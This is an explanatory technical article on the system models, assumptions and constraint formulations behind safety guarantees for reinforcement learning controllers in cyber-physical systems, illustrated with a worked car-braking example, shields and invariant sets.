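# System models and assumptions behind safety guarantees for reinforcement learning in cyber-physical systems

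## What a safety guarantee for a learning controller consists of

A cyber-physical system is a physical process that software controls through sensors and actuators, such as a car, a robot arm, or a power grid. *Cyber physical systems*, a glossary entry from NIST, the US standards institute, stresses that the computational and physical parts together determine how the system behaves. This matters for safety because whether a line of brake software leads to a collision depends on the mass of the car and the state of the road, which can't be read from the code.

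Engineers usually design a controller from a mathematical description of the process. Reinforcement learning (RL) is attractive where such a description is missing or too hard to write down. For this reason, *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos et al., 2025) describes RL as particularly suited to cyber-physical systems. At each time step, an agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a number that scores the step. The agent chooses actions according to its policy, which is now often a neural network. Learning means adjusting the policy to raise the expected return, where the return is the sum of rewards with later ones discounted: G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ between 0 and 1. Since the agent does not know at the outset which actions earn high rewards,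 it has to explore by trying actions whose consequences it cannot yet predict.

The standard model of the environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, an initial state, a set of actions, and a function P(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of landing in state s′ after action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. A car whose brakes fade as they heat up violates this assumption unless the modeller includes brake temperature in the state. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a delivery drone on a grid. When the drone flies north from cell 4A, it arrives in 4B with probability p, and with probability 1 − p the wind carries it into 5B, where there is a building.

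### Safety during training and safety afterwards

An agent that learns by trial and error finds out that an action is harmful by taking it. In a board game, a harmful action can only lose the game, but on physical equipment it can destroy the equipment or injure a bystander, and a good final policy does not undo the damage. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore treats a robot that learns quickly by crashing repeatedly as unacceptable.

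Penalising unsafe actions does not eliminate them. Könighofer and colleagues trained a simulated drone to deliver packages while a second drone tried to ram it, with a negative reward for each collision. The agent eventually learned to avoid collisions, but only after many of them. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that in a grid world with lava tiles, the unprotected agent settled at a reasonable reward but kept violating the safety requirement throughout training. More refined schemes adjust the weight of the penalty as learning proceeds. These tend towards a safe policy, but according to *ProSh* (2025) they carry no formal guarantee, either during training or for the final policy. Another common approach limits expected cost. *RECREG* (2026) objects that this enforces safety only in expectation, so a policy can stay within the limit even if a few of its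 runs are disastrous.

Letting a controller fail only in a simulator protects the equipment but adds the assumption that the simulator resembles the real system closely enough. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) describes the transfer from simulation to the real system as a research area in itself. In some cases, a controller can also learn safely on the real machine. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) derives a high-probability guarantee of safety throughout learning and tests its method on robot hardware. However, the guarantee requires regularity conditions on the system, and the paper still calls safe exploration a fundamental challenge.

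Safety during training does not guarantee safety afterwards. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, introduced the shield to RL, a component that checks the agent's action against a model and blocks or replaces it if it is not verified safe. If the shield replaces an unsafe action and the agent receives the reward for the replacement, nothing trains the agent to stop choosing the unsafe action, which may well remain in its final policy. If someone then removes the shield after training, that action reaches the actuators unchecked. For this reason, Alshiekh and colleagues require the specification to hold during both learning and execution.

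### A car and an obstacle

A small example makes the parts of a guarantee concrete. A car drives towards a stationary obstacle. Its speed is v and its distance from the obstacle is d. Every 0.1 s, the control period, a learned policy picks an acceleration, and the car holds that acceleration until the next decision. The policy can ask for up to 2 m/s² of acceleration. Full braking slows the car by at least 6 m/s². Between decisions the motion follows

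d′ = −v, v′ = a, v ≥ 0,

where the prime marks the rate of change, a is the acceleration, and the last condition means that the car does not roll backwards. The car must not hit the obstacle.

The example is a variant of one in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Fulton, Hunt and colleagues, 2020), about a car nearing a stop sign. Even in this very simple system, a command that looks harmless now may leave too little room at the next decision, because at 20 m/s the car covers 2 m between decisions. A policy rewarded for arriving early will also tend to brake late, when errors are most dangerous.

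### The guarantee as a conditional

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, separate an abstract guarantee, which someone proves about a model, from an operational guarantee, a falsifiable statement about the real system in its real surroundings. Assumptions connect the two:

(the model satisfies the abstract guarantee) and (the assumptions hold) ⇒ (the real system satisfies the operational guarantee).

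If the assumptions fail, the proof is still mathematically correct, but it no longer supports any conclusion about the car. Brunke and colleagues likewise argue that safety guarantees for learning in robotics can come only from the assumptions and structure in the problem statement.

A safety guarantee for a controller consists of three assumptions and a conclusion. The assumptions are that the state evolves as x₍ₖ₊₁₎ = f(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ), where u is the controller's action and w represents influences it does not control; that every wₖ stays within stated limits; and that the starting state x₀ lies in a stated set. The conclusion is that the specification φ holds, either in every run or with probability at least 1 − p. Leaving out any of these parts makes the guarantee false or empty.

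| Part | For the car | A counterexample if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| System model | The equations of motion, with full braking of at least 6 m/s² | Brakes that manage only 3 m/s² need twice the distance, and the same controller drives into the obstacle. |
| Environment assumptions | The obstacle stays put; the readings of d and v are correct | The obstacle is a parked van, and it rolls into a car that has already stopped. |
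| Initial states | Pairs of d and v from which the car can still stop | At 20 m/s and 1 m from the obstacle, the car hits it within the first control period whatever the policy commands. |
| Specification | d ≥ 0 at all times | "The car is safe" is neither true nor false of a car at rest with its bumper against the obstacle. |
| Claim | Hard: in every run. Probabilistic: for example, a collision on at most 1 trip in 1,000 | A fleet that makes 1,000 trips a day can meet the probabilistic bound and still average a collision a day. |

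The row on the specification matters because a formula can differ from the prose that describes it. Fulton and colleagues describe their stop-sign property in prose as x < m, where x is the car's position and m is the sign's, but their formula has x ≤ m. A car that stops exactly at the sign satisfies the formula but violates the prose description. The car here follows the formula, so stopping just as it touches the obstacle counts as safe.

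The line between system model and environment assumptions is partly a matter of convention, since a modeller can also write the obstacle's speed into the equations and set it to zero. The condition needs to be stated in one place or the other, and often it is not. Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on cyber-physical systems and tagged them by type. Modelling assumptions made up 53.8% of the tags, and sensing and perception together made up 8.5%. They take this as a sign that many analyses assume accurate sensing without saying so, though they allow that page limits may explain some of the gap. They also found that many safety claims hold only from particular starting states, and they warn that a user may assume a global property that nobody has demonstrated.

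The choice between a hard and a probabilistic claim also changes the model. In the drone example, a probabilistic analysis uses p and allows flying north from 4A if the risk is below a threshold. For a hard guarantee, the analyst drops the probabilities and treats the wind as an opponent, so flying north from 4A is unsafe however rare the gust is. Könighofer and colleagues note that hard guarantees can be unrealistic, for instance when other aircraft may behave highly irregularly. Brunke and colleagues also list a weaker level of safety, at which a penalty only encourages the system to respect its constraints. Such a penalty can be good engineering, but it doesn't guarantee anything that could be the "then" part of the conditional.

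Probabilistic safety claims depend on their own assumptions. *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) specifies dynamics with a noise term, a start inside the safe set, and a requirement to remain there with probability at least 1 − p. It also assumes that the distribution of the next state has a single peak. This assumption can fail on a road with patches of ice, where the distribution can have two peaks because the brakes either grip or slide.

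Alshiekh and colleagues build this condition into the shield itself. They prove that the system can violate its specification only after the environment has done something the model rules out. For the car, the guarantee holds until the van starts to roll. After that, the car may stay safe, but the proof no longer guarantees it.

### Randomness in the process and ignorance about it

Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty using the example of a car. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the process itself, such as the slight difference in the speed a car reaches when pushed twice with the same force. A probability distribution describes this randomness, and no realistic amount of measurement removes it. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance about the process, as when the designer knows only that the car's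 mass is between 950 and 1,050 kg. The mass is fixed, and weighing the car would reveal it. Badings, Simão and colleagues see no justification for assigning probabilities to the mass without some information about which values are more likely.

If the car approaching the obstacle has the same range of masses, brakes that exert 6,000 N slow it by 6.3 m/s² at 950 kg and by 5.7 m/s² at 1,050 kg. In the heavier car, the assumption of at least 6 m/s² is false at every stop, whereas random variation in grip makes only some stops too weak. If each stop has a 1% chance of being weak, a thousand stops will include about ten weak ones. If instead there is a 1% chance that the car is too heavy (assuming one is willing to give such a probability), either all of the thousand stops are weak or none are. The average is ten in both cases, but the risk to someone in this particular car is very different.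 A designer who wants a hard guarantee can plan for the worst case without estimating these probabilities, which here means fitting brakes that exert 6,300 N.

Collecting data about a system reduces ignorance about it but doesn't make it less random. *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (2018) uses the example of a coin, where more flips give a better estimate of the bias but each flip remains just as random.

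The two kinds of uncertainty often occur together. In the drone example, p describes the randomness of the wind, and the designer may not know p. Badings and colleagues discuss models that replace the single MDP with a set of MDPs, so that the designer can choose the policy with the best worst-case performance over the set. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) instead treats the unknown probabilities as random variables and applies a risk measure to the resulting return. This second approach needs a distribution over the unknown probabilities, which Badings and colleagues think a designer may lack.

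When a guarantee rests on data, Li and colleagues recommend writing the two layers separately:

Pr_D [ Pr_Ω [specification holds] ≥ 1 − α ] ≥ 1 − δ.

The inner probability is over what happens when the system operates, and α is the permitted probability of failure. The outer probability is over the data the designer collects, and 1 − δ is the confidence level. If the designer repeated the data collection many times, the inner statement would hold in at least a fraction 1 − δ of the repetitions. A figure such as "99% safe" is ambiguous unless the report says which of the two probabilities it refers to.

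### Fixed policies, shielded policies and clean test records

A proof about a fixed policy covers a single rule for choosing actions. It can be quite specific because the analyst knows what the policy will do in each state. Further training changes the rule, so the proof no longer covers the controller in the car.

A guarantee for a shielded system covers any policy that the shield restricts, including an untrained or badly trained one. In the stop-sign example of Fulton and colleagues, the agent may always brake, but it may accelerate only where a formula in distance and speed permits. The proof depends only on that restriction, so it still holds when the learner changes its policy. But the shield must stay switched on and its model must be right. Könighofer and colleagues stress that a shield's guarantees are always relative to its model of the world. Even if a shield keeps the system out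 of every state that the model marks as a collision, it cannot ensure that the vision system has recognised the obstacle.

Testing needs no system model, and the result is much weaker than people tend to expect. Suppose a fixed policy fails in each episode with probability q, independently of the others. The chance of N clean episodes in a row is then (1 − q)ᴺ. Setting this equal to δ and solving for q gives the upper bound that *CORE-RL* (2026) uses for a test without failures:

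q ≤ 1 − δ^(1/N), at confidence level 1 − δ.

About 45 episodes without a failure therefore show, with 90% confidence, that the failure probability is at most 5%. A 5% failure rate is far too high for a car. Lowering the bound to one in a million at the same confidence takes about 2.3 million failure-free episodes, and any failure during testing raises that number.

The mileage needed to demonstrate a low rate of road deaths is impractically large. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports a calculation by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal accident to demonstrate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles with 95% confidence. In the RAND study itself, *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) conclude that demonstrating reliability in terms of deaths and injuries takes millions of miles, if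 not billions.

Testing also relies on assumptions. The bound holds only if the test episodes resemble later use, so a clean record on dry roads does not cover wet ones. It also applies only to the policy that was tested. Fulton and colleagues point out that under a purely statistical approach, even a slight modification requires complete recertification, and a controller that keeps learning after deployment modifies itself continually.

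## Stating exactly what counts as safe

So far the specification for the car has been d ≥ 0 at all times, either in every run or with probability at least 1 − p. Many safe RL papers prove a different property and also call it safety. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common ways to write a safety constraint and finds that researchers have done little work on how they relate. Most guarantees use one of four kinds of constraint. In the formulas below, sₖ and aₖ are the state and the action at step k, B is the set of unsafe states, and H is the last step of a run.

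One of the most popular kinds limits the expected cumulative cost. The designer adds to the MDP a cost function c, which scores each state and action between 0 and 1, and a limit ξ. This gives a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), in which the policy π must satisfy

E_π[ Σₖ γᵏ c(sₖ, aₖ) ] ≤ ξ.

Much of the constraint's appeal is that its left side has the same form as the expected return, so a learner can subtract a multiple of the cost from the reward and then proceed as in ordinary RL.

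A per-step bound limits the probability of being in an unsafe state at each step taken by itself:

Pr_π[ sₖ ∈ B ] ≤ p, for every step k.

A per-run bound, which control engineers call a joint chance constraint, limits the probability that anything goes wrong during the whole run:

Pr_π[ sₖ ∈ B for at least one k ≤ H ] ≤ p.

A hard state constraint contains no probability at all:

sₖ ∉ B for every step k, under every disturbance that the assumptions allow.

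### Three levels of safety

Brunke and colleagues sort constraints into three levels. At Level III, the system satisfies every constraint at every step. At Level II, it satisfies each constraint at each step with at least a stated probability, which is the per-step bound above. Level I covers both the penalties mentioned earlier, which only encourage the system to satisfy its constraints, and limits on the expected total cost over a run. CMDPs therefore belong to Level I, even when the policy is proven to respect the cost limit. A design can mix levels, for example with a hard limit on motor commands and a soft one on position.

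*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) uses nearly the same division and adds what the designer must know for each level. Soft constraints need no explicit model, because the agent learns about safety from experience. Probabilistic guarantees suit systems whose errors and disturbances the designer cannot bound. Hard guarantees need a model that covers everything relevant to safety, and where no such model exists, Krasowski and colleagues consider provably safe RL inapplicable.

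The levels rank guarantees only roughly by strength. For example, a bound of 0.001 on the expected number of unsafe steps in a run is a Level I guarantee, but it implies that at most one run in a thousand contains an unsafe step. A Level II guarantee that each step is safe with 99% probability is far weaker.

### Why the four kinds are not interchangeable

At ten decisions per second, an hour of driving has 36,000 steps. Suppose that at each step a car that has been safe so far fails with probability one in a million. It then fails within the hour with probability

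1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)³⁶⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 3.5%.

To bring the hourly figure down to one in a million, the designer would need a per-step probability of about 3 in 100 billion.

The calculation uses the chance of entering an unsafe state, whereas the per-step bound limits the chance of being in one. A per-step figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the model does after a failure. A per-step probability of one in a million can mean an hourly failure probability of only one in a million if the unsafe steps all fall in the same few runs, but 3.6% if they all fall in different runs. If a crashed car stays crashed in the model, every run that ever failed is still in B at the last step, so the per-step bound also limits the chance of failure over the whole run.

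Expected cost has a similar problem, because it does not show how violations are spread over runs. Suppose the cost is 1 in every control period with d < 0 and 0 otherwise, where d is now the distance to the next obstacle. The table compares four made-up policies on one-hour trips.

| Policy | Expected number of unsafe steps | Expected discounted cost, γ = 0.99 | Highest probability of being unsafe at any one step | Failure probability per run |
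|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one unsafe step, at a random moment, in 10% of runs | 0.1 | 0.0003 | 3 in a million | 10% |
| B: ten unsafe steps in a row, at a random moment, in 1% of runs | 0.1 | 0.0003 | 3 in a million | 1% |
| C: one unsafe step in every run, at step 500 | 1 | 0.0066 | 100% | 100% |
| D: one unsafe step, at the very start, in 1% of runs | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1% | 1% |

Policies A and B look the same on every measure except the last, but A fails in ten times as many runs. A discounted cost limit of 0.007 would accept policy C, which fails on every trip, and reject D. This is because a violation at step 500, only 50 seconds into the trip, has a weight of 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.0066, compared with 1 for a violation at the start. A learner under such a constraint can lower its cost by postponing collisions instead of avoiding them.

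*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) contains an identity that makes the discounted cost easier to interpret. If the model charges a cost of 1 once, at the first failure, then

E_π[ Σₖ γᵏ c(sₖ, aₖ) ] = (1 − γ) Σₖ γᵏ Pr_π[ failure by step k ].

The right side is the probability of failure during a run of random length, which ends after each step with probability 1 − γ. So a discounted CMDP does bound the failure probability of a run, but with γ = 0.99 that run lasts about 100 steps on average, or 10 seconds. For an average of one hour, γ would have to be about 0.99997.

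Without discounting, a cost limit can stand in for a per-run bound, at a price. Wachi and colleagues give the inequality

Pr_π[ sₖ ∈ B for at least one k ] ≤ E_π[ number of steps with sₖ ∈ B ].

Limiting the expected number of unsafe steps to 0.01 therefore ensures that at most 1% of runs fail. It also rules out policy B, which fails in only 1% of runs but stays unsafe for more than one step when it does. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) also shows that limiting a suitable cost can guarantee a per-run bound, but that the two constraints are not equivalent.

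*Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) replaces the per-run bound with a riskier condition, a minimum average probability of being safe across steps. The paper notes that this condition is necessary for safety but not sufficient. For example, an average of 99.9% over 1,000 steps allows one unsafe step in every run. The paper therefore tightens the minimum enough to protect the system up to a chosen horizon.

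The per-run probability is usually what people care about, but Wachi and colleagues call problems that constrain it quite challenging to solve directly and report that most work relies on approximations or extra assumptions. Mestres and colleagues do train against a per-run bound, and they tried their method on a humanoid robot and a small drone. Under their theorem, the policy may exceed the bound by an error term that depends on the bias of the estimates and the number of trial runs. They acknowledge that the version they ran on the robots does not meet all the theorem's assumptions.

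### Safety, liveness and endless runs

All four kinds above use a fixed set of unsafe states. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a notation for requirements on whole runs that combines statements about single states with operators such as G ("always"), F ("eventually"), X ("at the next step") and U ("until"). The car's requirement is G(d ≥ 0). The requirement that it reach its destination is F(arrived).

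G(d ≥ 0) is a safety property, and F(arrived) is a liveness property. A safety property rules out something bad, and any violation happens at a definite moment. *RECREG* defines it as a property for which every violating run has a finite beginning that no continuation can turn into a satisfying run. Once the car has hit the obstacle, nothing it does later makes G(d ≥ 0) true. A liveness property requires something good to happen eventually, and any finite beginning can still lead to a run that satisfies it. A car that has not arrived after ten hours may still arrive, so no finite recording can show that F(arrived) is false. Shields enforce safety properties because there is a last moment at which a different action could have prevented a violation.

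A system can satisfy a safety specification without doing anything useful. For example, a car that never leaves the garage satisfies G(d ≥ 0). Adding a deadline such as "arrive within ten minutes" helps, and the deadline is also a safety property because it has a definite moment of failure. *RECREG* includes an example from the Atari game Seaquest, in which the player's submarine rescues divers. The example requires the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. Whether a state violates this rule depends on how long ago the submarine picked up the diver, which the current state of the game may not reveal. An automaton with 31 states can count those steps. When an MDP is small enough to tabulate, the method combines it with such an automaton to form a new MDP, in which the rule again amounts to avoiding a fixed set of states. For Seaquest, it instead trains a neural network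 to predict violations from the history of play.

The formula G(d ≥ 0) requires safety at every future step, with no time limit, and this often makes a probabilistic guarantee impossible. Suppose that, whatever the policy does, a car that has been safe so far fails at the next step with probability at least p > 0. The probability of staying safe for n steps is then at most (1 − p)ⁿ, which tends to zero, so the car eventually fails with probability one. If p is one in a million and there are ten steps per second, the car fails within 100 hours with probability at least 97%. Models with unbounded noise often have this problem. For example, if a normal distribution describes the gusts acting on a drone, a gust large enough to make it fail is possible at every step.

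Over an unlimited run, the total risk can stay finite if the system reaches a state in which it can no longer fail, such as parked with the engine off, or if the risk per step shrinks fast enough. *RECREG* gives an example of the second case, in which the risk at step t is at most 6ε/(π²(t + 1)²), and these terms add up to ε. If ε is 1%, the allowed risk after one hour of driving is about 5 in a trillion per step. Few physical machines become safer at that rate as they age, so a specification with a stated duration, such as a trip or an hour, is usually more realistic.

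### What a learner can establish from samples

An infinite horizon causes a second difficulty when the transition probabilities are unknown and the agent must learn from observed transitions. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) asked which LTL formulas an agent can learn to satisfy with a guarantee. Their standard is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. For any ε and δ, the learner must return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best achievable. The number of samples may grow at most polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ, and the numbers of states and actions, and it must not depend on the transition probabilities, since the learner does not know them.

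They prove that a formula is learnable in this sense if and only if it is finitary, which means that for some fixed H, the first H steps of a run always determine whether the run satisfies it. For example, "d ≥ 0 for the next 36,000 steps" is finitary, but "d ≥ 0 forever" and "the car eventually arrives" are not.

A pair of small MDPs shows why. The agent starts in state g and has two actions. In one MDP, action 1 leads with probability p to a good state h, and action 2 leads with probability p to a bad state q. Otherwise the agent stays in g. In the other MDP, the actions swap roles. Repeating the right action leads to h with certainty and repeating the wrong one leads to q with certainty, no matter how small p is. But until the agent has seen a transition out of g, it can only guess which MDP it is in, and in N tries it sees such a transition with probability at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. From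 this, Yang and colleagues derive a minimum number of samples:

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

With δ = 0.1, this comes to about 160 samples if p is 0.01 and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Because p can be arbitrarily small, no number of samples suffices for every MDP. Yang and colleagues ran existing learning algorithms on this example with p between 0.1 and 0.001, and the number of samples needed to succeed 90% of the time rose steeply as p fell.

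At about the same time, Alur and colleagues proved in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that no PAC algorithm exists for the class of safety specifications. Yang and colleagues describe this as a weaker version of their own theorem. The explanation behind it is that safety over an endless horizon is not robust to modelling errors. Alur and colleagues give an MDP in which an arbitrarily small change to the transition probabilities changes the best policy, and the new best policy is certain to fail in the original MDP. For the car, a model in which the brakes never fail gives almost the same predictions for the next hour as one in which they fail once in a billion stops, but over an endless series of stops the car is certain to fail under the second model.

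Discounted rewards don't have this weakness, because a small error in the transition probabilities changes the discounted return only a little. However, Alur and colleagues show that a safety specification cannot, in general, be translated into a discounted reward. For any discounted reward, there are transition probabilities under which maximising it does not maximise the probability of satisfying the specification, so a guarantee about the reward may not hold for the specification.

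Extra knowledge about the environment restores learnability. The best-known assumption is a lower bound on every transition probability that isn't zero. If the agent in state g knows that p is at least 0.01, then 230 tries will show it a transition with 90% probability, and it can plan accordingly. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, use a different quantity, the recurrence time T. This is roughly how long one has to watch the system before its long-run behaviour has shown itself. Given T, their algorithm needs only polynomially many samples. If T is unknown, it can be bounded from the smallest transition probability p_min and the number of states |S|:

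T ≤ 2|S| · log(ε/2) / log(1 − p_min^|S|).

For ten states, a smallest probability of 0.1 and ε = 0.1, this bound is about 6 × 10¹¹ steps, or 1,900 years at ten steps per second. The true recurrence time may be much shorter, but the designer would need other information to know that.

Assuming a smallest probability is also peculiar for safety work. Setting it at 0.01 means assuming that anything that can happen will happen at least once in a hundred tries on average. That excludes brakes that fail once in a million stops, and covering such rare failures is a large part of the purpose of a safety guarantee.

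*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that doesn't need to know the bound. The algorithm works in stages, assuming a smallest probability of 1/2 in the first stage, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third, and so on, while tightening ε and δ in the same way. At some stage the assumed value drops below the true one, and with probability one the algorithm returns only optimal policies from some point on. That point depends on properties of the MDP that the learner doesn't know, so an engineer cannot tell at any given stage whether the algorithm has reached it. This limits the guarantee's use to someone who has to approve a car on a particular date. These results also concern finite sets of states. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) lists guarantees for learning LTL objectives as an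 open problem for continuous states and actions, such as the car's distance, speed and acceleration.

The theorems are about agents that have only samples, so they do not rule out proofs from a given model. A PAC guarantee compares the learned policy with the best available one, so a positive result does not make a system safe. If the best policy crashes in 20% of runs, a nearly optimal policy crashes at least as often.

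### Specifications that are met and still wrong

A system can satisfy its specification in every run and still hurt someone if the specification omits a hazard. The car's state consists of d and v. No formula over these variables, including G(d ≥ 0), would protect a cyclist riding alongside, because neither variable depends on where the cyclist is. Krasowski and colleagues mention that designers often have to add safety-relevant dimensions to the state used for ordinary control. They also warn that a hand-written reward may omit features of the task, and that the agent may then learn unsafe behaviour that scores well. A formal specification is more precise than a reward, but a person still has to identify the hazards it should cover. Designers omit some hazards deliberately, such as collisions caused by other road users.

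The other weak point is the labelling function, which in LTL decides which statements, such as "the path is clear", are true in each state. Yang and colleagues describe it as a classifier, and the probability in their theorem is the probability that the sequence of labels satisfies the formula. The labels are correct by definition in the theory, but a car's perception software has to produce them from camera images and can mislabel states. Brunke and colleagues leave perception and state estimation out of their review.

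Label errors can easily outweigh everything else in the calculation. A real violation requires either that the labels violate the formula or that some label is wrong, so

Pr[real violation] ≤ Pr[labels violate the formula] + Pr[some label is wrong].

Suppose someone proves that the labels violate the formula on at most one trip in a million, but the software fails to detect an obstacle on one trip in a thousand. The bound on real collisions is then about one in a thousand, and improving the proof to one in a billion would hardly change it. Training can make these collisions more likely. If the training penalty also comes from the labels, the agent is not penalized for driving into an obstacle that the software misses, so training will push the policy towards that route if it is faster.

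## Hard guarantees from models with bounded disturbances

A hard guarantee requires a limit on the disturbances, but not their probabilities. In the model xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ), every disturbance wₖ must lie in a known set W, the disturbance set. In the car example, w can be the amount by which deceleration under full braking exceeds 6 m/s², say between 0 and 4 m/s². The car carries out all other commands exactly.

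W has to be bounded because unbounded noise, like the drone's normally distributed gusts, makes a failure possible at every step. Krasowski and colleagues included some papers that assume unbounded disturbances in their survey of provably safe RL, but only because the methods would be provably safe if the disturbances were bounded.

### The invariant set and the proof by induction

A shield has to keep the car out of states where a collision is unavoidable, as well as keeping the next state safe. For example, at 20 m/s and 5 m from the obstacle, the car has not hit anything yet, but it will within 0.3 s whatever the policy commands.

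A robust control invariant set makes this precise. It is a set C that contains no unsafe state and has the following property:

for every x in C there is an action u such that f(x, u, w) is in C for every w in W.

The quantifier over u comes before the one over w because the controller picks u before it knows w. A single action therefore has to work against every disturbance in W.

In state x, the shield admits an action u only if f(x, u, w) is in C for every w in W, and it replaces any other action with an admissible one. Safety follows by induction. The first state x₀ is in C by assumption. If xₖ is in C, at least one admissible action exists by the definition of C. The shield sends an admissible action to the actuators, so xₖ₊₁ is in C for any disturbance in W. Every state of the run is therefore in C, which contains no unsafe states.

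This proof does not depend on how the agent chooses its actions, so a shield's guarantee covers any policy, even one trained to crash.

C may also change over time. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) proves the same result for a sequence of safe sets, one for each time step. From each state in the set for step t, some action must lead into the set for step t + 1. Such a sequence could describe a gate that closes at a known time, but the designer has to supply the whole sequence and a controller that keeps the state inside each set at its time step.

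The induction uses four premises:

- The disturbance bound is correct. One disturbance outside W can carry the state out of C, and the proof then stops at that step.
- The run starts in C. If a driver hands over control at 20 m/s and 30 m from the obstacle, the car needs 33.3 m to stop and no shield can help.
- The shield can find an admissible action and send it. The definition of C guarantees that one exists among all the actions in the model, but an agent that chooses between +2, 0 and −2 m/s² does not have full braking on its list. The shield must then be able to act outside the list.
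- The check finishes before the action is due. If it runs late, the shield can treat the action as unverified and use a fallback controller, provided that the fallback action is ready.

The shield also has to know xₖ, so sensor errors and delays need assumptions of their own.

### The car example solved

At a constant deceleration b, a car with speed v stops after v/b seconds and covers v²/(2b) on the way. For the car, the set

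C = all pairs (d, v) with v ≥ 0 and d ≥ v²/(2b), where b = 6 m/s²,

is robust control invariant, and the action that keeps the car inside is full braking. If the brakes deliver exactly 6 m/s², the remaining distance and the stopping distance shrink by the same amount. If they deliver more, the stopping distance shrinks faster. C is also the largest such set, because outside it a car whose brakes deliver exactly 6 m/s² hits the obstacle.

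Now suppose the policy asks for an acceleration a for one control period T. During that period the car covers vT + aT²/2 and reaches the speed v + aT. To be in C afterwards, it needs a remaining distance of (v + aT)²/(2b). The shield can therefore allow the acceleration only if

d ≥ vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b).

At v = 20 m/s, with a = 2 m/s² and T = 0.1 s, the three terms are 2.00 m, 0.01 m and 34.00 m, for a total of about 36.0 m. The formula also covers the time between decisions because the car never rolls backwards, so if d is at least 0 at the end of a period, it was at least 0 throughout.

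A shield that only compares d with the current stopping distance is unsafe. When d is 33.4 m and the car needs 33.3 m to stop, the shield lets it accelerate. One period later, the car is travelling at 20.2 m/s with 31.4 m left and needs 34.0 m to stop. It hits the obstacle at 5.6 m/s, even though its brakes work exactly as assumed.

The correct formula leaves no safety margin either. A car that accelerates at 36.02 m and then brakes fully stops less than a centimetre from the obstacle. That satisfies the specification, but most designers would want a margin.

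For most systems, nobody can write down C by hand like this. Three common methods either compute C or check actions without it.

### Safety games on a finite abstraction

If the model has finitely many states, an algorithm can find the largest invariant set by working backwards from the unsafe states. Alshiekh and colleagues and Könighofer and colleagues describe this as solving a safety game, in which the agent chooses actions, the environment chooses disturbances, and the environment wins if the state ever becomes unsafe. The algorithm starts with the set D₀ of unsafe states and repeats

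Dₙ₊₁ = Dₙ together with every state x in which, for each action u, some w in W gives f(x, u, w) in Dₙ

until a round adds nothing. In the drone example, cell 4A joins in the first round, because the wind can push the drone into the building at 5B whether it flies north or east. The states left over at the end are the winning region, from which the agent can avoid the unsafe states forever. This takes time proportional to the size of the graph of states and transitions.

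The car has infinitely many states, but if we ignore that, the first round adds the states in which it is travelling at 20 m/s with less than 1.97 m to go. This distance limit rises to 17 m after ten rounds and settles at 33.3 m, the stopping distance, after 34 rounds.

A continuous system first needs a finite abstraction, in which each state stands for many real ones. The abstraction may be coarse and may leave out the probabilities, but Alshiekh and colleagues require it to allow every behaviour of the real MDP.

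In their example of a hot-water tank, the shield needs little knowledge of the system. The tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out per second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while the valve is open. After each switch, the valve has to keep its setting for three seconds. The resulting game has 602 states, and the shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of maximum inflow with no outflow would take the tank from 94 litres to 100. The agent's task is to save energy, and the relation between energy use and water level is unknown, but the shield doesn't need it.

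Coarser cells make the analysis more conservative. In the car example, suppose the designer groups speeds into cells 1 m/s wide. Full braking for one period may slow the car from 19.9 to 19.3 m/s, which is in the same cell. The abstraction must therefore allow for braking that leaves the car in its cell, and the environment can choose this outcome at every step. The car then never stops in the game, so the algorithm marks every moving state as dangerous. With cells 0.5 m/s wide, each period of full braking moves the car down by at least one cell, but the game guarantees only 0.5 m/s of slowing instead of 0.6. The calculated stopping distance from 20 m/s rises from 33 m to about 40 m, before any rounding of the distance itself.

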